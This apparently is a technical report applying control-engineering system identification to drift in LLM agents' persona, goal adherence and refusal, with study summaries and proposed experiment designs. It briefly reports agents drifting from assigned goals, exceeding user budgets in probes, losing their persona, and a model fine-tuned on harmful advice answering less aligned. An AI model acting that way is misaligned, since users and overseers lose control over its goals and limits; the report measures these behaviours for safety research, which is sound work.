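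Language models can produce self-sustained oscillations. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The request stayed the same, and in the main experiment the model was given only the latest version of the text. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, on 1,000 English sentences, and repeated the test with Chinese sentences and longer passages.

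The texts tended to settle into two alternating forms. In one example from GPT-4o mini, the filibuster was a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

Wang and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average normalized edit distance between T[i] and T[i−2]

The normalized edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. On the English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, which had a relatively weak cycle.

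A text that stopped changing would have a τ of 1, so a high τ doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Comparing all the rounds with each other gives better evidence. Even-numbered versions resembled each other, as did odd-numbered ones.

The researchers tried several ways to break the cycle:

| Change | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
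| Synonyms for 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The cycle also persisted under random switching among four prompts, alternation among four models, and more random sampling. Choosing less likely paraphrases weakened the cycle but preserved the meaning less well.

The task helps to explain the cycle. Each paraphrase has to differ from the current text, and a model is likely to meet that requirement by returning to the previous version. When Wang and colleagues asked for a version that differed from both of the last two, the models settled into three-step cycles. The researchers also found two-step patterns in other reversible tasks, including translation back and forth between languages. In translation, however, the requested direction alternates, so part of that pattern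 is a forced response.

An ordinary conversation doesn't require each reply to differ from the last, so these results don't show that an agent's persona would oscillate. Some agent tasks are closer to the paraphrasing loop. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeatedly tried to fix bugs in a program. Some runs ended up alternating endlessly between a correct version and an incorrect one.

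A loop can appear to oscillate under one output measure but not another. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) tracked the meaning of repeated paraphrases and found that it converged. The wording could still have cycled, since two paraphrases can alternate while their meaning stays almost the same. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes similar work by Perez and colleagues, in which the toxicity and positivity of repeatedly rewritten texts moved toward equilibrium values.

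### A 64-turn test with emotional tone

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied an agent's input periodically over the turns of a conversation and measured how its persona, goal adherence or refusal responded. The nearest match, *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025), includes a sine term in its mathematical account of how a persona develops. A frequency response has to be measured from an agent's reactions to periodic messages, so the sine term does not provide one.

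Emotional tone would be a suitable input for a first test because it can vary without asking the agent to do anything harmful. The user could make 64 routine requests about planning a community garden, in tones from flat to enthusiastic. The experimenter would prepare several versions of each request and have separate raters score their enthusiasm from 0 to 1. At turn t, the user would send the version closest to

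u[t] = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πt/P)

with a period P of 24, 16 or 8 turns. Each session would use one period. The order of the requests should vary randomly between sessions, so that difficult requests don't keep coinciding with an enthusiastic tone.

Half the sessions would use an inverted wave. Subtracting their average score from the other sessions' average and halving the difference would remove ordinary drift and the second harmonic. Averaging the two groups would remove the main response and leave the drift and second harmonic.

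In other sessions, the tone would stay at 0.5 throughout to show whether the agent drifts or oscillates without a varying input. This control matters because behavior can change a lot over 64 turns. For example, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models followed test instructions less accurately after persona interviews than after task dialogues, but only in conversations of fewer than 60 rounds.

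Forked probes would measure the three outputs separately at every turn. One probe could be a neutral question, with the answer scored for persona. Another could give the agent a chance to exceed a budget that the user set at the start. A third could be a harmless request that sounds harmful, to test whether the agent refuses.

The analysis would leave out the first 16 turns to let the response settle. The remaining 48 contain a whole number of cycles at each period. If the agent followed the 0.8 equation, the results would be:

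| Period | Gain with carry-over of 0.8 | Lag | Gain with no memory | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 turns | 1.63 | 3.8 turns | 2.5 | 1 turn |
| 16 turns | 1.24 | 3.2 turns | 2.5 | 1 turn |
| 8 turns | 0.70 | 2.2 turns | 2.5 | 1 turn |

The agent with no memory has the same response to a constant input as the other agent. Its lag is one turn because the equation counts the reply to a message as the next turn. Its gain and lag are the same at every period, while the other agent's vary with the period.

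Fitting a wave also makes yes-or-no measures more practical. With 20 sessions per period and one refusal test at each turn, the 48 analyzed turns provide 960 answers. If the refusal rate is near 50% and the answers are independent, the margin of error for the height of the wave is about 4.5 percentage points. An estimate from one turn across the same 20 sessions would have a margin of about 22 points.

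The experimenter should also compare the agent's response across cycles. Old messages stay in the context, so an agent might react to the average tone of the whole conversation. With a 16-turn wave, that average swings by about 0.2 times the wave's amplitude in the second cycle but only 0.09 times in the fourth. The agent would appear to become less sensitive to tone, even though it applied the same rule throughout.

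## Where do the linear and time-invariant assumptions fail?

An agent whose tone follows the average tone of the whole conversation is linear, since a message twice as hostile moves the average twice as far. But it isn't time-invariant, because one hostile message makes up a sixth of the average at turn 6 and only a sixtieth at turn 60. An impulse response measured early in the session would therefore greatly overstate the effect of a later hostile message.

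Linearity itself has two parts, scaling (doubling an input) and superposition (combining inputs), so a researcher has three assumptions to test.

### Twice the dose, twice the response?

To test scaling, a researcher sends the same kind of message at several strengths and divides each response by the message's strength. In a linear system, these ratios are all equal. In the text-injection experiments described earlier, twenty times as much text raised net switching less than fivefold, so the ratios were not equal.

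Linearity eventually fails for any bounded score, such as a refusal rate, which can't exceed 100%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured how a persona approaches such a limit. The researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would, and then asked the model a new question. The probability that its answer matched the persona rose slowly at first, then steeply around 50%, and then flattened out. Steering the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations shifted the whole curve.

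One equation describes both effects:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + g·N^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of a matching answer, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The left side is the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fit.

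The effects of steering and examples add in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 2% of the time, and each of several equal inputs adds 2 to the log-odds. The first input raises the rate to about 13%, the second to about 53%, and the third to about 89%.

| Number of inputs | Log-odds | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 53% |
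| 3 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 98% |

The second input raises the probability by 40 percentage points, almost four times as much as the first, while the fourth adds only 9 points. A researcher who tested one input and extrapolated linearly would expect a probability of 24% after two inputs.

Scoring in log-odds would fix this example, but it wouldn't make every input's effect proportional to its size. Bigelow and colleagues' equation raises the number of examples to a power below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before, even in log-odds. Their experiment also placed all the examples before a single question. In a live session, the agent's own replies would come between the inputs and add to or counteract their effect.

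### Do two inputs add up?

Testing superposition requires four groups of sessions: one with neither input, one with each input alone, and one with both. If superposition holds, the effect of both inputs together equals the sum of their separate effects.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the linear assumption roughly holds. A model chose between two tasks while the researchers steered its activations. Pushing one task up and the other down moved the probability of choosing the first from about 5% to about 95%. Steering only one of the tasks produced roughly half that swing, as expected if the two effects add.

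This result fits addition in probability better than addition in log-odds. If the pushes added in log-odds, one of them should have produced about 70% of the full swing. But the published figures average over six personas, and averaging S-shaped curves can produce a straighter one. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume in advance which scale makes effects add.

An always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, failed the test completely. Paul had begun to refer to Paul as someone else, and Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* The agent received regular automated check-ins, or heartbeats. Its software supplied the persona instructions when a session started but left them out whenever the session resumed.

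Experiments tested the effects of heartbeats and missing instructions separately and together. With the instructions present on every turn, heartbeats never made the agent treat Paul as someone else (0 of 20 sessions). The agent also never did so when the instructions were missing on resumed turns after a rich conversation with a human (0 of 20). When it lost the instructions and received heartbeats, it treated Paul as someone else in 31 of 40 sessions. The separate effects add up to zero, but the combined effect was large. However, the human conversation may have actively supported the persona, so it may not have been a neutral substitute for heartbeats.

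The effect didn't scale with the number of heartbeats either. After the agent lost its instructions, one heartbeat led to some kind of failure in all ten sessions, and so did fifteen. Only the form of the failure changed: half the agents replied to the human with only the code for acknowledging a heartbeat after one heartbeat, but none did after fifteen, when they explained instead that the message was for someone else.

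### One, two or three disturbances

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of both superposition and time invariance. The researchers turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier ones. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, worked through each task with and without a disturbance, such as a false premise, three times per condition. A task counted as solved only if a judge model and human assessors agreed that both the answer and the reasoning were right.

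The experiment measured scientific problem solving, not persona, goal adherence or refusal. But its agents worked live, so each disturbance affected later turns through the agents' own replies, as it would in an experiment on drift.

In one part of the study, the researchers placed one, two or three disturbances of the same type at different turns. The table shows the average accuracy loss across the eight models, in percentage points. The last two columns give the calculated loss expected from two and three disturbances, respectively.

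| Disturbance | One | Two | Three | If the losses added | If each had an independent chance of ruining the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terminology | 5 | 8 | 11 | 11, 16 | 10, 15 |
| False premise | 27 | 48 | 61 | 54, 81 | 46, 60 |
| Altered data | 36 | 44 | 52 | 72, 109 | 58, 72 |
| Conflicting sources | 7 | 21 | 17 | 13, 20 | 13, 19 |
| Misleading method | 45 | 74 | 72 | 90, 134 | 67, 77 |

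Simple addition fails, and for two types of disturbance it predicts losses of more than 100 points. The last column instead assumes that each disturbance independently ruins a task with probability p, so the share of tasks that survive n disturbances is (1 − p)ⁿ. For false premises, this rule comes within two points of both measurements. The flattening in that row therefore doesn't require the disturbances to interact, because a task that has already failed can't fail again.

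Repeated data errors did less damage than the rule predicts, possibly because some tasks are more vulnerable than others, so the second error often hits a task that the first has already ruined. With conflicting sources, two disturbances did three times as much damage as one, but three did less than two. These results are noisy, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash the loss went from 16 points to 20 and then to 1 as the number of disturbances rose from one to three.

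Another disturbance presented a correlation as a cause. One instance lowered accuracy by 88 points on average, and for three models the loss was exactly the same with one, two or three instances. Their accuracy had probably reached zero after the first, so any further effect could not be measured.

The calculated columns are approximate. The rule uses each model group's accuracy without disturbances, which comes from the main experiment, but the repeated disturbances required tasks with several suitable turns. A single misleading method lowered accuracy by 45 points in these tasks and 34 in the main experiment, so the two sets of tasks weren't equivalent. Each extra disturbance also came at a different turn, so the effect of the number of disturbances can't be separated from the effect of their position. A cleaner test would use the same tasks to measure disturbance A at turn 3, disturbance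 B at turn 6, and both together.

### Does it matter when the input arrives?

Lyu and colleagues also placed single disturbances early, midway or late in the task. These are again average losses of accuracy in percentage points.

| Disturbance | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terminology | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Changed units | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
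| Contradiction of an earlier step | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Correlation presented as a cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Misleading method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

The position of a disturbance clearly affected accuracy, but this is consistent with time invariance. Accuracy depends on the state of the task at the end, and an early disturbance has had more turns to fade by then. If the three positions are equally spaced, a first-order LTI model predicts that the accuracy loss grows by a constant factor from each position to the next. For changed terminology, the loss grew by factors of 1.7 and 1.6. Lyu and colleagues suggest that late disturbances leave less opportunity for correction, which is much the same explanation.

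Other rows are harder to reconcile with a fixed response. Presenting a correlation as a cause did the most damage in the middle of the task. Of these failures, 84% appeared immediately, so the peak is hard to explain by an LTI response that builds up for a few turns and then fades. The turns of a scientific task also serve different purposes, such as gathering evidence or drawing a conclusion, and the same mistake may matter more for one purpose than another. Individual models can also distort an average. The early-to-late rise for misleading methods came largely from Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose loss rose from 43 points to 75.

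The delays are stronger evidence against time invariance. After a bad citation, 74% of failures took at least two more turns to appear, compared with at most 6% after a change in terminology. Lyu and colleagues explain that an error in the evidence can stay hidden until a later step uses that evidence. If so, the delay depends on the task's plan, because a false figure has no effect until the agent uses it, whether that is on the next turn or ten turns later.

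A researcher could test time invariance directly by sending the same message at turns 5, 30 and 60 in separate sessions, each paired with an undisturbed copy, and comparing the responses the same number of turns after the message. End-of-session scores wouldn't allow this comparison because each message would have had a different number of turns to take effect.

### More than one resting state

A stable LTI system settles at one level for each constant input, whatever its starting point. In such a model, a single insult therefore cannot permanently change an agent's tone unless the insult remains as an input. An agent with two resting levels could switch from one to the other after a large enough disturbance and stay there.

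In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such patterns in debates. Seven models discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first with a copy of themselves and then with other models. When the models debated copies of themselves, their replies began in similar places in embedding space and then separated into regions characteristic of each model. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself much more than the others. The regions also appeared when the models had no side to defend, and selected debates ended in comparable regions when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds.

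The study's separation score is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own replies. Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the score always exceeds 1 because the distance between two groups of replies includes the spread within each group. Two identical groups would score 2, and the reported scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence.

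These results are consistent with a linear model, because different language models are different systems and each can have its own single resting state. An agent with several resting states under the same conditions would contradict the linear model, but each language model returned to its usual region in the repeated debates, which suggests it has only one.

When different models debated each other, the distance between their final replies was 24% smaller on average than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. A pair of linear equations can describe this difference by giving each model a different sensitivity to the other. A model playing the user is also part of the system, so an agent's measured drift may depend on which model it talks to.

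Comparing agents with different starting points gives better evidence of several resting states. In the simulated investment fund, Qwen3-235B kept to its goal for 30 steps but generally drifted further when it inherited another model's drifted history. However, the inherited text stayed in the model's context, so the text may have acted as a continuing input.

Repetition loops are a clearer case. A model can write ordinary text or fall into repeating a phrase under the same settings. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, shows that at low sampling temperatures the chance of leaving a loop is roughly proportional to

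e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and Δ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the repeated token and its closest rival. In the small models GPT-2 and Pythia, the gap grew with each repetition and then leveled off. At a temperature of 0.5, an increase in the gap from 2 to 4 would make escape about 55 times less likely. The same random slip that frees the model early in a loop would rarely free it later, so loops break time invariance as well as linearity. Nobody has shown that personas trap modern agents in the same way.

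### When a tiny change redirects the text

In a stable linear system, a tiny change always has a tiny effect. *Chaos in reason* tested whether this holds for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, turned off random sampling, and compared the resulting texts.

In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs at first produced the same words. The change was present only in the internal activations, where it sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different word in one of the runs. That word became part of the context for everything after it, and the texts quickly diverged.

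Physicists describe such sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent, λ, the rate at which nearby paths separate:

d[t] ≈ d[0]·e^(λt)

Here d is the distance between the two paths. With λ = 0.05 per token, the distance would double about every 14 tokens. A positive λ in a bounded system is a standard sign of chaos.

The measured distances didn't follow this exponential curve. They stayed small, jumped at the first different word and then leveled off. The estimated exponent was negative before the jump and positive around it, so the estimate depends on which part of the record a researcher fits. *Chaos in reason* therefore concludes that the choice of discrete words prevents a robust estimate, and proposes counting the tokens until the first difference instead. Farid likewise lists the exponent for text generation as unmeasured.

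Before the model samples a word, its response to small changes is close to linear. Within a single pass through the network, the internal disturbance was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a power of 1 would be exactly linear.

Runs can also diverge in wording and still behave alike. For example, two replies can share hardly a sentence and be equally polite. Average behavior can respond smoothly even when single runs don't. If a slight change in the user's tone raises the chance of a curt reply from 50% to 51%, most runs will be unaffected and a few will change completely, but the average curtness will rise by a small, predictable amount.

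### Loops that a linear system can also produce

A system is path-dependent if its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one. Any system with memory, linear or not, is path-dependent, so path dependence alone is little evidence for or against linearity.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of trials when the clarification came first and 42.8% when an ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. A simple fading memory should give a clarification the most weight when it comes last, but both models did worse in that order. Lin and colleagues argue that the models had already committed to one interpretation before they saw the clarification, although they caution that the order effect could overlap with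 a bias toward recent text.

Hysteresis is a kind of path dependence. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, the heating can be on or off at 19, depending on whether the room is warming or cooling. Researchers often look for hysteresis by plotting the output against the input as the input rises and falls, and checking whether the two paths enclose a loop.

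*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* reports a related area measurement for agents with an added emotional state. In a scripted 25-turn conversation, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The study compared how positive the emotional state was as it declined and as it recovered.

| Added emotional state | Loop area | Runs that recovered |
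|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| First-order memory | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Moderate inertia (μ = 0.8) | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| High inertia (μ = 0.95) | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The zero holds by construction, and the other areas don't prove nonlinearity, because the rules that update the emotional state are linear. They combine into one equation:

v[t+1] = 2μ·v[t] − μ·v[t−1] + (1 − μ)·s[t]

Here v is the stored emotion, s is the sentiment of the current exchange, and μ is the inertia. With μ = 0, the equation becomes v[t+1] = s[t], so the "first-order memory" in this experiment was only a one-turn delay.

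The equation also explains why the high-inertia agent didn't recover. At μ = 0.95, a disturbed emotion oscillates with a period of about 28 turns, and the swings take 27 turns to shrink by half. The conversation ended before one full cycle. At μ = 0.8, the period is about 14 turns and the half-life about 6. These calculations treat sentiment as an outside input. In the experiment, the emotion also affected sentiment through the agent's replies, and that feedback could be nonlinear.

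Even the 0.8 equation from the start of this report produces a loop, because its output lags behind its input. For a sine wave, the loop is an ellipse with area

π × (input amplitude) × (output amplitude) × sin(phase lag)

With an input amplitude of 1, the loop's area is 4.1 at a period of 20 turns, 1.2 at 200 turns, and 0.25 at 1,000 turns. The area shrinks because the output has more time to follow a slower input. The thermostat's loop would remain no matter how slowly the temperature changed.

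Few agent sessions are long enough for such slow waves, but holding the input steady works too. One group of sessions would start with a neutral user who becomes moderately hostile, and another with a very hostile user who softens to the same moderate level. Both users would then stay at that level. If the agent's tone settles at different levels in the two groups, lag can't explain the difference. The old messages must also have left the context, or they could still be acting as inputs.

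### What changes during a session

Several ordinary features of agents break the LTI assumptions even if the language model never changes. The most basic is that the context grows. As Farid points out, a conversation whose state is its whole text never returns to an earlier state, so a message at turn 60 acts on a different system than it would have at turn 6.

Truncating old text breaks time invariance when turns vary in length, since one insult may leave the context after 10 turns and another after 40. If every turn had the same length, each message would leave after the same number of turns, and truncation wouldn't break time invariance. *Chaos in reason* shows that the amount of visible text can affect whether and when a model's altered and unaltered runs separate. With a context of only a few tokens, the runs separated almost at once. With a medium context, the altered prompt was cut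 off before the texts differed, and the runs never separated. With a long context, they separated after a delay.

Compaction depends on how full the context is, so its timing relative to a message varies. *ContextEcho* found that compaction hardly changed the average level of persona drift. Even so, an agent could respond differently to a new message after compaction than before it.

Losing instructions partway through a session can change an agent abruptly, which violates the time-invariance assumption. In one recorded session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first and second turns, while the conversation history stayed intact. Putting the persona instructions back restored the agent's behavior in all ten sessions tested. A researcher who saw only the messages might have mistaken this software change for gradual drift and fitted a half-life to it.

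The change can also be hard to see. Of the 37 agents that had stopped acting as Paul, 13 returned to normal conversation after a user contradicted them. In further tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents who they were. All 17 that had kept their instructions answered as Paul, but only 1 of the 18 that seemed to have recovered did. A score based on tone alone would have counted the other 17 as recovered.

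Tools add memory outside the conversation. An agent that writes a mistaken assumption into a program will encounter it again whenever it reads the code. Lin and colleagues found about twice as many traces of abandoned interpretations in coding tasks as in writing tasks, and suggest that early assumptions become part of a program's structure. Tools can also amplify small differences. A one-character error can replace a passing test result with a long error report, which completely changes the agent's next input.

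Random sampling itself is less of a problem, because a linear model can include noise. But a randomly chosen phrase stays in the context and becomes an input for later turns. The amount of noise can also depend on the agent's state. For example, a yes-or-no refusal measure has about five times as much variance when the refusal rate is 50% as when it is 95%.

### Where a linear model can still serve

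Engineers use linear models for many nonlinear systems by keeping to a range in which the curve is nearly straight. The S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues measured is nearly straight between probabilities of 30% and 70%, where a straight line through the midpoint is off by at most about one percentage point. Between 20% and 80%, the error reaches about five points, and the line rises above 100% well before the curve reaches 95%. An experiment on refusal should therefore use borderline requests and mild changes in the input, not requests that the agent almost always accepts or refuses.

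A short window limits how much the system can change. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the context grows tenfold between turns 1 and 10 but by only a tenth between turns 100 and 110. A linear model is more likely to fit the later window, if no compaction occurs during it. The window must still be several times as long as the half-life to capture enough of the decay.

The operating condition, including the persona, instructions and tools, also has to stay the same. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the same steering pattern appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, so one coefficient fitted across both would not describe either persona. Fitting a separate model for each persona might work well.

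Averaging over many runs turns jumps in individual runs into rates that can change gradually. But an average can hide a split between groups of runs, as with the planted false fact, so the experimenter should plot the individual runs too.

Within these limits, a linear model can predict how an agent's average tone responds to a slightly irritable user between turns 100 and 120, but we can't infer from it that the effect of a threat at turn 5 would have the same half-life.

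## How should an identification experiment be run, and which model should be fitted?

The experiment proposed below addresses a narrow question, how an agent's tone responds to a slightly irritable user. Every step is established practice in control engineering or statistics. The input is the irritability of each user message, which separate raters have scored from 0 to 1, and the output is a judge's score for the agent's tone.

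1. Fix the setup. Record the model version, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and compaction rule, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Start each session from a copy of one of about 20 saved conversations of similar length.
2. Run undisturbed sessions with a neutral user to find the equilibrium level, any trend and the spread of the scores. Split these sessions at random into two groups and compare them. The difference should usually be indistinguishable from zero.
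3. Choose the input and write out its whole sequence before the session starts.
4. Fork the session for every measurement and discard the fork.
5. Assign sequences to sessions at random, shuffle the order of the user's tasks, and run disturbed and neutral sessions side by side.
6. Fit models to half of the sessions, starting with the simplest, and use another quarter to choose among them.
7. Predict the last quarter from the inputs alone. Include some sessions with an input shape that played no part in the fitting.

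*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* studied retrained models, but its results show why steps 1 and 5 matter. After fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful advice, a model gave about as many aligned answers as a control when it reasoned first, but its share of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning off. Scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A researcher who ran all the neutral sessions first could therefore mistake a change of server for an effect of the input.

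The neutral sessions also need as many turns as the disturbed ones. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of a Qwen model talked for 30 rounds, then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. In two scenarios, their answers shifted about 0.91 points more than those of a baseline group that never talked. But copies that wrote alone, with the same number of model calls, also shifted about 0.7 points more than the baseline. Without that control, a researcher would have attributed the whole shift to conversation.

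### What each input reveals

In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) advise engineers to choose an input that covers the conditions in which they will use the model. Every model is an approximation, and the experiment determines the conditions under which it is accurate.

| Input | What one session reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single pulse | The response to one message, including any delay | A small effect, measured once |
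| Step | The accumulated effect of a lasting change | Little detail about fast effects |
| Random on-off sequence | The whole impulse response | Relies on effects adding up and not depending on timing |
| Sum of sine waves | Gain and phase at several periods, and signs of nonlinearity | Needs finely graded messages and several repeats |

The on-off sequence needs by far the least data if the agent is close to LTI. Suppose the user is irritable on a random half of N turns and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the estimated effect at each lag (number of turns since the input) is then about 2/√N, or 0.2 for a 100-turn session. Single pulses would need 100 sessions for the same precision, 50 with a pulse and 50 without.

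A few pulses and steps are still worth running to check the assumptions behind that saving. An on-off sequence also can't show whether the response is proportional to the strength of the message, because u and u² are identical when u is always 0 or 1. Adding a middle level solves this.

A step is the natural choice for studying a lasting change. In the 0.8 equation, the final effect of a step is five times the effect of a single message one turn after it is sent, so detecting the step's effect takes about one twenty-fifth as many sessions.

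The theoretically best input depends on how much the researcher assumes. For a first-order system, Schoukens and Ljung recommend white noise, such as a random on-off sequence, to estimate the impulse response lag by lag. If only the time constant is unknown, the best input is a single sine wave, with a period of about 28 turns for a carry-over coefficient of 0.8. But the researcher needs a rough estimate of the time constant to choose that period. A single sine wave also yields only a gain and a phase, which is too little to reveal a second, slower effect.

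A sum of sine waves can measure the response and test for nonlinearity in the same session. For example, a 32-turn pattern could combine waves that complete one, three and seven cycles, and the user could repeat the pattern three times. A linear agent's response would contain only those three frequencies. A squared term in the response would add waves with even numbers of cycles, while a cubed term would add some with odd numbers missing from the input, such as five. Differences between the repeats give the noise level. Schoukens and Ljung recommend repeating the experiment with new random phases. But the waves share the input's limited range, so each is weaker than a single wave would be.

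### When the user reacts to the agent

In this protocol, the experimenter writes the input sequence in advance. Real users, and language models that play users, react to what the agent has just written, and so do many tools. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the output affects the input. (The agent also reads its own earlier replies, but that feedback is part of the system under study.)

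Suppose irritability has no effect at all on an agent's tone, which simply varies and carries over from turn to turn. The user, however, becomes more irritable when the agent is curt:

y[t+1] = 0.8 y[t] + e[t+1]

u[t] = r[t] + 0.2 y[t]

Here y is curtness, e is random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and r is the user's own mood, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A regression of the next curtness score on the user's irritability gives a slope of 1.23, although the true effect is zero. This happens because curt replies make the user irritable and also tend to precede other curt replies. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

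Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* groups the remedies into three approaches. The direct approach ignores the loop and fits the agent's equation to the recorded inputs and outputs. In the example, regressing the next score on both y[t] and u[t] gives the correct coefficients, 0.8 and 0. The direct approach avoids bias only if the noise model is correct, as Ljung and Forssell (1999) explain in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*. If the scores contain judge error, the simple regression becomes biased again, because the user reacts to the actual reply and not to the judge's score.

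The indirect approach estimates how the output responds to the external signal r, then calculates the agent's own response from that estimate and the known rule by which the user reacts. This works for a thermostat, but not for a person or a language model, because nobody can write down the rule they follow.

The joint input-output approach looks more practical for agents, because it requires only that the experimenter add a random signal and record it. On randomly chosen turns, the experimenter could privately instruct a model playing the user to be irritable. If the instruction raises the message's rated irritability by 0.6 on average and the agent's next score by 0.3, the estimated effect of irritability on the score is 0.5 per unit. This assumes that the instruction affects the agent only through irritability. If it also makes the messages shorter, the estimate includes the effect of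 length.

Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, show that closed-loop estimates are inaccurate at frequencies where the feedback works well. A monitor that corrects most of an agent's drift would therefore make it hard to learn how the agent drifts without the monitor. Nonlinearity adds a further error. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), fitting a nonlinear system from an external signal reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

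Sometimes the experimenter wants to know how the agent and user behave together. If the agent follows the original 0.8 equation and the user reacts as above, the carry-over coefficient of the pair is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The half-life rises from 3.1 turns for the agent alone to 6.6 turns in conversations with this user. To measure the longer half-life, the experimenter can leave the loop closed and compare sessions with and without the random instruction.

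### How many sessions are enough?

To detect a difference of δ between disturbed and neutral sessions, the number of independent sessions needed in each group is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For a difference of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, n is about 174, or 348 sessions in all.

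The requirement grows quickly as the effect fades. For a single pulse in the 0.8 equation:

| Turns after the message | Effect | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 153 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 374 |
| 10 | 0.07 | about 3,500 |

The same sessions can supply measurements at every lag, but testing many lags makes false alarms more likely. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among ten lags raises the number of sessions needed to detect a 0.3-point difference from 174 to about 296 per group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes power calculations and corrections for multiple tests.

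Asking more questions in each session takes less compute than running more sessions, but the answers from one session share a history. If a session takes a friendly turn early, all its forks start from that friendly context. A hundred forks would measure that session very precisely but would not show how much another session would differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats the independently started session as the experimental unit. Zheng and colleagues likewise counted each group of eight interacting agents as one observation.

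The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike answers from the same session are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sessions. With m probes per session at the same lag, the information is equivalent to

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ten probes per session, the requirement of 174 becomes:

| Intraclass correlation | Ten probes are worth | Sessions per group |
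|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 answers | 17 |
| 0.15 | 4.3 answers | 41 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 answers | 80 |

Published correlations were measured on groups other than forked probes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found values of 0.08 to 0.16 among coding agent sessions in the same repository. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, correlation among six paraphrases of a question multiplied the variance by up to three, which implies a ρ of about 0.4. The undisturbed sessions in step 2 would give the value for forked probes.

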